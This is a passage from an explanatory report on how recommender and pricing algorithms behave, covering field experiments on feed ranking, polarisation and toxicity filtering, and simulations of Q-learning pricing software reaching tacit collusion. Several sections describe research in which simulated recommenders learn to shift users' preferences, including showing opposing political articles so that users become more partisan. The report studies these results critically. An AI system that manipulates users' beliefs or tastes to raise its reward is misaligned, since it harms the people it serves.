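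Two checks suggest that the bonus caused the increase. Treated users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. behaved like the control group. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the bonus did not affect, hardly changed.

### Did the software discover a taste?

Luo and colleagues call their explanation forced exploration. They suggest that the platform had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and collected too little evidence to correct the error. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the software kept using it after the campaign.

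Their model can be reduced to two steps. The software first revises its estimate:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × true taste

where w is larger when the data are more informative. It then changes the feed only if the estimate has moved by more than some threshold, since updating has costs. Suppose a viewer would ideally like half her feed to be celebrity content, but the software thinks 20% is right, and the threshold is 10 points. With routine data and w = 0.2, the estimate moves to 26% and nothing changes. With the campaign's data and w = 0.5, it moves to 35% and the feed changes.

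If this is right, the campaign should have changed the whole feed, and it did. Games rose from 3.9% to about 4.1% of recommendations over the next eight weeks. Anime and sport also gained, while books, cars and current affairs declined. The subjects that gained most tended to be those already shown alongside celebrity videos in celebrity fans' feeds.

People became more likely to watch the recommended videos in almost every subject, and the increase had no clear relation to how close the subject was to celebrity entertainment. If the reminders had instead worked as advertising, by making people keener on celebrities, the increase should have been mainly in subjects close to celebrity entertainment. Luo and colleagues conclude that the software had become better at choosing videos within each subject.

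Other results fit the theory less well. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% of its earlier level in those eight weeks, compared with 3.9% for games, which is odd if the software had mainly learned that users like celebrity content. The theory also predicts the biggest changes among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates roughly follow this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

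A simpler possible cause of the changes in the feed is the time of day, which the platform's ranking takes into account. People who stay up later may get more games and anime because it is late. Luo and colleagues could not inspect the software, and they acknowledge that people may have become more attached to the app in general. The platform could test their explanation by showing reminders to two groups and leaving one group's reactions out of the training data.

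On the forced-exploration account, the software was correcting an error about people's tastes, and it improved by the standard of its ranking formula. The campaign failed because that formula gave no weight to sleep. The study measured viewing, not well-being, so it doesn't show whether the extra viewers were glad they had stayed up. The reminders may have worked on some people. Among users who had not used the app at night in the previous week, treated users used it slightly less at night than the control group, although the difference was only marginally significant.

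### Could a recommender learn to change people?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has raised the more serious possibility that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning could choose items for their long-term influence on a user's interests and beliefs, as well as for their immediate appeal. It might then learn to make users easier to predict or satisfy. The tennis example shows how this could improve the recommender's results, since the error fell when the fans became more alike.

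*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change their own inputs. A news service can predict clicks more accurately by understanding its readers better, by changing their interests, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

An obvious safeguard is to make the software short-sighted by rewarding it only for the current click. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which one action loses half a point now but adds a full point in the next round. Short-sighted software should never take that action, and with ordinary training it almost never did. It often did when they added a method that trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Copies that happened to take the action scored better and were duplicated, even though each copy's training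 rewarded only the present round.

They then simulated a news service in which seeing an article increases interest in its topic, and readers who dislike the top article visit less often. The copying method made predictions more accurate, but it also sped up changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Moving the copies between separate groups of users had largely solved the problem in the simple game, but did not work well in this simulation. Companies that try many versions of a feed and keep the best performers select in a similar way, so a short-sighted objective may protect users less than it seems to.

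*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect to be offered. Users with certain tastes choose more consistently, which makes high engagement easier to achieve. The researchers score the items users pick separately by the users' current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

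| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best by the usual measure, but its users ended up choosing things they would originally have found worthless. The short-sighted recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalised version gave all three scores equal weight, which protected users' original tastes but lowered engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-term version.

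A company might not accept that loss. Carroll and colleagues also say that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes. Someone who discovers opera through a recommender, for example, has moved away from her original tastes.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a test for manipulation that compares the software's recommendations with those it would make if it were trained in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the recommendations differ, the software is exploiting its influence over users.

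A simulated recommender offered 30 political articles in a row from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one. Each article from the opposing side made such users keener on their own side. The software learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying a user's politics. It then showed mostly opposing articles for another quarter, and articles the user agreed with for the rest.

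Showing this user a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks. Suppose it also raises the chance of each later left-wing click by 5 percentage points, an invented figure. If 20 articles remain, it gains one click, which outweighs the loss. If fewer than six remain, the gain is smaller than the loss. The simulated centrist's preferences stayed the same because nothing the software showed could change them.

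A much simpler program, which chose its first ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source, got about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming, because the software learned to manipulate users when a safer policy would have done almost as well. But the result also means that a company in this simulation could avoid the manipulation and lose few clicks.

### Reasons to doubt it

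The researchers built the power to change people into all three simulations. Krueger and colleagues chose rules that made readers' interests shift, Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and Kasirzadeh and Evans used a greatly simplified version of research on polarisation. The simulations show that software can learn to exploit such effects, but not how large the effects are in real users.

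Psychologists have good evidence that people tend to like things more after seeing them more often. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) describes a study in which each extra exposure raised ratings by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The increase was only 0.03 points when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. So repeated exposure can change tastes, but perhaps not by much, and the effect depends on how people encounter the item.

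Sceptics also doubt that real recommenders plan this well. Most reinforcement learning seems to repeat what has worked before, and a slow change in someone's politics would be hard to trace to a few articles among thousands. Krueger and colleagues themselves distinguish between an incentive existing and a system learning to act on it.

Another possibility is that people mostly watch what they already wanted to watch. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) models users who choose according to their preferences, with the most extreme topics appealing strongly to only a few. In this model, an extreme recommendation has little effect on users who aren't interested in it. A researcher who counts recommendations without tracking what people choose could therefore overestimate the recommendations' influence.

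These objections are stronger against the idea that a recommender plans to reshape its users than against gradual influence, which needs no planning. Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes too, and repeated selection between versions could favour those that shift tastes most.

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice, and no field experiment seems to have done so since. The sleep-reminder study comes closest, since it found changes in behaviour that lasted for weeks. But the researchers think the software found tastes that people already had, and viewing records alone aren't enough to tell reliably whether software discovered a taste or created it. A better test would randomly assign people to a short-sighted or a long-term recommender, then compare what they choose away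 from the app.

### Creators learn too

Creators respond to a recommender as well as viewers do. People who make videos and posts watch their own statistics and produce more of whatever ranks well. Some YouTube creators changed the length of their videos for this reason, and publishers and political parties told Facebook they were adapting to its ranking too. Perdomo and colleagues treat this kind of adaptation as a special case of performative prediction.

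Suppose a ranking formula rewards comments. A woman who makes calm videos about bicycle repair adds an insulting remark about electric bikes, and her audience doubles. Her rivals copy her. The next model has fewer calm repair videos to recommend, so even a viewer who never comments will get more insults. He can't fix this by training his own feed, because creators have stopped making many of the videos he would prefer.

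The usual experiments can miss this loop. If a company tries a new formula on 1% of viewers, creators have little reason to change what they make, so the full effect appears only after the company gives everyone the formula. Restoring the old formula may not quickly undo the effect if creators of calmer videos have quit.

Creators can also draw the wrong lesson from a post that succeeded by luck. A post that happens to get a few early likes may rise in the ranking, reach more people and collect more likes, even if it is no better than other posts. In *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence*, Gaffney and colleagues (2026) registered a field experiment to measure this effect in a news feed for the social network Bluesky. They planned to divide about 9,000 users among nine separate "worlds", three for each of three ranking rules.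 If the same post succeeds in one world and fails in another under the same rule, much of the difference is probably due to chance.

One rule counts a post's interactions, and the other two divide that count by the post's views. Under the first rule, a post with 50 likes from 1,000 views beats one with 10 likes from 100 views. Under the other two, the second post can win because its like rate is 10%, compared with 5% for the first. The researchers also adjust these rates towards the average, so that a single like from a single view doesn't send a post to the top.

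The trial was due to run from June to September 2026, and its public registration contains no results. Gaffney and colleagues expect that rules that spread attention more evenly may also make it harder to predict which posts succeed. Small publishers would then get more chances but find it harder to tell from one success what to make next.

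## Do engagement-ranked feeds harm people, and does changing the ranking help?

The Bluesky trial tests which posts succeed under different rules, while other field experiments have tested how a feed's ranking affects its readers. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign real users to different treatments in their normal setting, so any later difference between the groups comes from either the treatment or chance. Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike supporters of the other party compared with their own. Participants usually rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

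### Turning the ranking off

During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta on a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram, one of which replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), this changed the political content of the feeds substantially and people used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

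Other experiments in the series reduced reshared posts, showed people less from sources that shared their politics, or removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes affected attitudes either.

The people in these experiments were already using ranked feeds when the researchers took the ranking away. The experiments would have missed any lasting influence ranking had already had on their politics, so the results don't rule out such an effect.

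### Turning it on

Gauthier and colleagues could test this because X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023 they recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed each person normally used, and paid each of them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the ranked feed.

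| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities (average) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

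People who switched to the ranked feed ended up with views much like those of people who had always been on it. Across all the questions about policy and current events, their views moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For people who switched the ranking off, the change was 0.02 standard deviations and could easily have been due to chance. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people supported.

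The shift in opinion seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. Only people who think the new opinions are worse would consider it harmful.

Several hundred participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was about the same in both. News organisations accounted for 11.3% of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 26.7% in the chronological one, and political activists for 27.3%, compared with 21.5%.

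Elon Musk may have wanted this result, but his preferences can't be the whole explanation. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, six years before Musk bought Twitter. A formula that rewards reactions could have the same effect if conservative activists are good at provoking them.

### How both findings can be true

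Gauthier and colleagues think the influence lasts because people follow accounts that the ranking shows them. Suppose a woman follows 50 accounts that all post equally often, and five of them belong to conservative activists. Those five supply 10% of her chronological feed. She tries the ranked feed, likes some of what she sees and follows five more activists. When she switches the ranking off, activists supply 10 of every 55 posts in her feed, or 18%. An experimenter who compares her with someone still using the ranked feed will see little difference, although the ranking has changed what both of them read.

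The data fit this explanation. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched, though there had been no such difference at the start. Switching the ranking off had no clear effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

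Experiments in which people quit Facebook provide some indirect support. Quitting removes both the ranking and the accounts a person follows, and in a 2018 experiment it reduced political polarisation.

There are other possible explanations. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more often. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the result, but people who seek out a setting may also differ in personality. Facebook in 2020 also had a different owner from X in 2023 and less political content. The Meta experiments are therefore good evidence that a chronological feed won't quickly change the attitudes of established users, but they only weakly support the claim that ranking never influenced those attitudes.

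### Moving hostile posts down the page

A chronological feed changes many things at once, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. A browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

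The experiment took place during the 2024 election campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with normal feeds, one treatment group spent a week with hostile posts moved far down the page, which cut the number they saw by 91%. Another received about 11 extra hostile posts a day. Each treatment group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. Both 95% confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first), so the true effects could be tiny. During the week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated themselves about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale, but a survey afterwards found no lasting difference in emotions. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience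 of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues detected no change in time spent, likes or reposts. They found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that is generally true, X could demote hostile political posts without losing much engagement, provided it kept showing people other political posts. But a week is too short to tell whether people would gradually lose interest, or whether the warmer feelings would last.

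### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a larger and longer test. Its organisers invited researchers to submit ideas for better ranking, expert judges chose three, and the organisers added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these rankings to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, including 2,729 whose feeds it did not change.

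Two of the rankers used software from Google that scores the tone of a post. The more elaborate one calculated

score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity

where "bridging" averages six qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, "manipulation" covers things like fearmongering and moral outrage, and "toxicity" covers insults and threats. Suppose a thoughtful post scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on the three parts. Its total is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.35. A passionate post that argues well but also stirs up anger might score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, for a total of only 0.1. The simpler ranker used the bridging part alone and would have put the angry post first.

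Another ranker, Diverse Approval, is closest to what researchers usually mean by bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that win approval from people who normally disagree. A language model estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how valuable and interesting an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post, and the lower estimate became the post's score. A post rated 5 and 2 therefore ranks below one rated 3 and 3, even though its average is higher. Stafford notes in *Another algorithm is possible* that similar methods already help to select the Community Notes that correct misleading posts on X.

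The table compares each ranker with the unchanged feeds. The first two results are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks a difference statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Polarisation | Reported experience | Minutes a day, all platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Constructive posts move up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Constructive posts move up, hostile ones down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.06 |
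| Challenging Stereotypes | Politically surprising posts replace the most political ones | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | Posts for both parties replace political ones | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.30* |
| Add News | Posts from 95 reliable news outlets appear | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.03 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.19 |

All five estimates show a fall in polarisation, but the average fall is very small. At 0.027 standard deviations, it would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of polarisation to the 49th. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40, a change that is not significant at the 5% level by itself. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change would undo two and a half years of growth.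 They also say the change is similar to the 2.1-degree change in Piccardi and colleagues' study, but that study measured only feelings about the other party, whereas part of the narrowing in the Challenge came from people feeling slightly cooler about their own.

The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even for the people whose feeds contained extra news.

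People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They were asked, for example, whether they had recently learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and Challenging Stereotypes removed other posts to make room. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that reading more about the other party may be depressing. The organisers also admit that they never properly tested the rankers on users beforehand.

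Diverse Approval had the smallest effect of the five rankers on polarisation, so Stafford is too generous in calling the experiment another success for bridging. The differences between the rankers are too uncertain to put them in order, but demoting hostility and adding news produced the clearest results.

### Was it "without sacrificing engagement"?

The paper's full title claims less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook, 0.20 minutes less on Reddit and 0.32 minutes more on X. Participants used the three sites on their computers for less than nine minutes a day in total, so relative to average use on each site, time fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by 11% on X. Total time fell by about 2%, with a confidence interval from a fall of nearly 5% to a tiny rise.

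Stafford notes that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, but it rose on X. Meta would lose users' time on Facebook and get nothing from the gain on X. The organisers say they don't know why X was different. Stafford speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief.

The gain on X also depended on people who had spent more than five minutes a week there before the experiment. When Stray and colleagues excluded them, the gain disappeared and total time on the three platforms clearly fell. The pooled time figures are also within a thousandth of a minute of those for the two Uprank Bridging rankers alone. Those two started a month before the others, and the statistical method mostly compares people with the same starting date, so the pooled figures probably provide little information about the other three rankers. One of those three, Diverse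 Approval, cut time on X by half a minute a day.

However, the total number of likes, comments and other reactions did not fall. The paper's abstract also makes a more cautious claim than its title, concluding only that better ranking does not "necessarily" conflict with the platforms' business. That is fair for X, but the results for Facebook and Reddit suggest that better ranking would slightly hurt their business.

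The organisers expect larger benefits if a platform adopts such a ranking for everybody. They couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Wider adoption might also change what people post. Less polarised users might share less divisive material, and politicians and journalists might write differently if constructive posts spread further.

Creators might instead learn to game the ranking software. A predicted "bridging" score is a proxy too, and nobody had a reason to game it while it affected only a few thousand readers. The team had already dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly detected long comments, much as some reward models learn to favour long answers. Several members of the team are now building open-source ranking software for Bluesky, which may show whether the scores remain useful once creators know about them.

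### When hiding abuse makes people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether hiding toxic posts improves mental health. The participants were 664 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. For six weeks, a browser extension hid posts and comments from the treatment group if software predicted that more than a third of readers would call them toxic. Part of the control group had the same proportion of posts hidden at random, in case missing posts annoyed people regardless of their content.

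Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the treatment group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.25. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Random hiding had no such effect, and the symptoms were still higher twelve weeks after the start.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think a filter that hid toxic posts made people lonelier, since loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. A rude post from a cousin still tells you what your cousin is upset about, and watching other people behave badly may help you feel better about yourself. The increase in loneliness was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users, and almost absent for people who mainly used Reddit, which organises discussions around topics instead of friends. The researchers suggest putting a warning on toxic posts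 instead of hiding them, and treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from influencers.

The explanation makes sense, but the result needs to be replicated. The sample is small, and the effect is larger than the benefit of quitting Facebook entirely, which was 0.09 and 0.06 standard deviations in two experiments that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge moved toxic posts down the feeds of 1,400 people for months, and their well-being hardly changed. That study used different questions and left the posts available further down, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. Together they give little reason to expect that a less toxic feed will make people happier.

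### Compulsive use

These experiments changed what people saw but left in place the features that keep them scrolling. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke EU law. The Commission objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations (European Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2026). It also thought TikTok's screen-time tools did little because people could easily dismiss them (Computer Weekly, *European Commission TikToks addictive design breaches EU law*).

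That is a regulator's judgement about a design, and it doesn't measure how much each feature adds to compulsive use. *Addictive online design*, a review published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre in November 2026, covers the business model, the psychology, the policies that might help and the gaps in the evidence.

A survey may find that people who scroll for hours have more trouble concentrating or sleeping. But poor sleepers may also reach for their phones at night, and a survey at one point in time can't show which came first. Experiments in which people give up Facebook show cause, but they test the whole platform, including the friends and the news, rather than the ranking alone. Research on Facebook's arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 estimates that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This research has the same limitation, and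 Facebook was then very different from today's TikTok.

The best causal evidence on a ranking change may be the Chinese sleep-reminder experiment, although it didn't measure whether people had tried to stop. A platform could test endless scrolling by giving a random group of users a feed that stops after 50 posts, then asking everyone a few months later how often they had stayed longer than they meant to. TikTok could run this experiment far more easily than any outside researcher.

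### What each alternative costs

A chronological feed is simple, and users can understand why they see each post. On X, news organisations make up more than twice as large a share of the chronological feed as of the ranked one. But people use chronological feeds less, and an account that posts fifty times a day takes up fifty times as much room as one that posts once. The experiments also suggest that accounts people followed because of the old ranking would stay in their feeds after a switch.

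Ranking by stated preference relies on surveys that few people answer. In Milli and colleagues' study, this kind of ranking mainly removed posts from the other political side.

Bridging-based ranking requires someone to decide which groups count. If the groups are Democrats and Republicans, the method can't detect that a post divides, say, tenants from landlords. It also ranks even a true or urgent post poorly if one side doesn't care about the subject. A minority with a justified complaint could find it hard to reach anyone. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict more constructive rather than eliminate it, but a formula that rewards agreement can't easily distinguish between those aims.

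A company can also choose its ranking by long-term value, such as whether people still use the service and are satisfied with it a year later. This would catch mistakes like Facebook's extra notifications, but it takes time and many users. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. The effects may also be tiny. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 21,500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.027 standard deviations. A big platform has enough users, but it can't wait a year before every small change, so it still needs a quicker proxy for everyday decisions.

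The last option is to let users choose what they see. In October 2026, Meta gave Facebook users AI-powered controls over the posts and short videos it recommends, according to *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026). Meta's *User Control* explains that people can name topics they want to see more or less of, or switch to a feed of recent posts from accounts they follow. Meta gives up little by offering these controls, because it can still rank by engagement within the topics people choose. But someone who wants politics without insults can't easily express that as a topic. *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) reports that when similar controls reached Instagram's main feed in June, users couldn't ask for more posts from accounts they followed.

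Controls also help only the people who use them. X's chronological feed was one tab away in 2023, yet 76% of the people Gauthier and colleagues recruited were on the ranked feed, which was the default. In December 2026, under a settlement with state attorneys general, Meta began letting American teenagers, but not adults, opt out of Instagram's algorithm (Bell, 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*). If Instagram works like X, a teenager who opts out will keep seeing the accounts the algorithm led her to follow until she unfollows them.

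## Can pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without being told to?

Pricing software may be learning from a rival program's reactions to its own prices, much as a recommender learns from viewers whose behaviour it has already changed. But its objective is usually profit, which is what its owner wants, rather than a proxy. If two rival programs both learn to keep prices high, their owners get what they wanted and their customers pay more. That would be a conflict of interest between firms and customers rather than drift, though possibly nobody at either firm planned it.

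### Why the threat of a price war can keep prices high

Much of the research on this question uses a simulated market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make, and they set their prices at the same moment, over and over again. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, worked out what a firm earns in each period of this market if it can charge only 1.47 or 1.93:

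| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.93 | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| Firm charges 1.47 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

The lower price is the competitive price. When both firms charge it, neither can earn more by changing only its own price, even if it could choose any price. The higher price is the monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would choose. Economists call any price above the competitive price supracompetitive.

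If the firms competed only once, each would charge 1.47, because that price earns more whatever the other charges. Each would then earn 0.223, although they could have earned 0.338 each.

But they meet again. Suppose each firm charges 1.93 until the other undercuts it, and then charges 1.47 for ever, a strategy known as grim trigger. As in Bellman's equation, γ makes later profits count for less. With γ = 0.95, staying at 1.93 is worth 0.338/(1 − 0.95), or about 6.75. Undercutting is worth 0.368 now and 0.223 in every later period, which comes to about 4.60. So it pays to keep the price high. In general, it pays as long as

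γ ≥ (0.368 − 0.338) / (0.368 − 0.223) = 0.21

A firm that can choose any price would undercut by less and earn more by doing so, which raises the threshold to about 0.4. The same kind of threat can hold prices anywhere between the competitive and monopoly levels. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high by reacting to each other in this way, without an agreement.

### A table with 3,375 entries

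Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether software could discover such a strategy by itself. They used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each situation s and each price a. The entry estimates the firm's total future profit, discounted by γ, if it charges a now and the best price in the table from then on. After each period the program updates one entry:

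new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in s′)]

Here r is the profit just earned, s′ is the next situation, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience can move the estimate.

For example, suppose both firms charged 1.93 last time and the program now tries 1.47, which earns 0.368. Its old entry for this move is 6.00, and the highest entry for the new situation is 5.50. With α = 0.15 and γ = 0.95,

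new Q = 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.368 + 0.95 × 5.50) = 5.94

The undercut earned more than usual that period, but its entry still fell because it led to a worse situation. If this happens often enough, that entry will fall below the one for staying at 1.93, and the program will stop undercutting.

In the full experiment each program could choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs could not communicate, and they had no information about how customers behaved. The simulation divided customers between the firms with a standard formula:

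firm 1's share = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 stands for people who buy nothing. If both firms charge 1.47, each sells to 47% of customers. If both charge 1.93, each sells to only 36%, and 27% of customers buy nothing.

A program that always picked the best price in its table would never test the others, so at first it chose almost entirely at random. The chance of a random choice in period t fell as e^(−βt). In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, β was 0.000004, so the program still chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million. The researchers stopped a session once neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods, which typically took between 400,000 and several million periods.

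### What the programs did

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured success by

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0% at competitive prices and 100% at monopoly prices. Across all their values of α and β, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the main setting it was 85%, which means that each firm earned about 0.32 per period instead of 0.223. With three firms the gain was 64%, and with four it was 56%. It fell below 60% when a competitor kept entering and leaving at random.

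High prices alone don't prove tacit collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Two checks suggested that this wasn't the cause. Programs with no memory, which can't react to a rival's last price, ended up close to competitive prices. So did programs that gave little weight to future profits, with a profit gain of only 16% at a discount factor of γ = 0.35.

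Calvano and colleagues also forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies. In a typical case, both firms had been charging 1.78. After the forced cut, the other program lowered its price by 13%, to about 1.54, and prices usually took five to seven periods to return to their earlier level. The undercutting firm lost 3–4% of its discounted profits on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The researchers interpreted the price response as punishment followed by forgiveness.

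In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) translated the original program from Fortran into Python and got the same results, with profit gains of 70–90% and price wars after an undercut, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. But a faithful translation keeps every assumption of the original, so it can't show whether real markets work this way.

### Is the price war a punishment?

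Den Boer and colleagues use the two-price game to show that a pair of strategies can pass the forced-cut test without amounting to collusion. Suppose firm B responds to any undercut by firm A by charging the low price for one period, but A keeps charging 1.93 however often B undercuts. If a researcher forces A to cut its price, both prices drop and recover, and A loses money, so B's response looks like a working threat. But B could undercut A forever and earn 0.368 each time, so prices stay high only because B hasn't tried it.

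Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, looked for this problem in the 15-price game. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs and then switched learning off. The forced-cut test worked as before, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. However, when they forced one program to raise its price, its rival usually responded with a price cut too. In 914 pairs, prices ended up in the same place from all 225 possible situations. A return to high prices is therefore weak evidence that the programs are responding to an undercut in particular.

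Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best long-term plan for each program against its partner and found that it would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. Calvano and colleagues had found that their programs gave up only about 0.2%, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that as the loss from a single wrong move, whereas their own figure allows for repeated undercutting. When they trained five pairs for as long as the original study had, the best plan would still have raised profits by 10.4% on average.

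In another test, the programs faced a grim-trigger opponent, which keeps its price high until it is undercut and then keeps it low for ever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs undercut it, so those programs had not learned to account for the threat of retaliation.

Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They pointed out that after a small forced cut, both prices fall further before they recover, which is easier to explain as punishment than as the system simply returning to its earlier prices. This is reasonable evidence that retaliation plays some role. But the newer results show that the threat of retaliation deters only a single clumsy undercut, and that a cleverer competitor could exploit these programs for profit.

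Pricing algorithms may keep prices high without threatening to punish rivals that undercut them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) sets out a theory in which firms using Q-learning lock in high prices without any such punishment, so a test that looks for punishment would miss them. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what every other price would have earned. When both were set to ignore future profits, the programs that made this extra calculation reached competitive prices, while the others could stay well above them. Customers pay the same whatever keeps prices high, but the cause affects how long the high prices will last. If prices are high because the programs don't work out what other prices would have earned, better software should bring them down.

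### Can firms wait that long?

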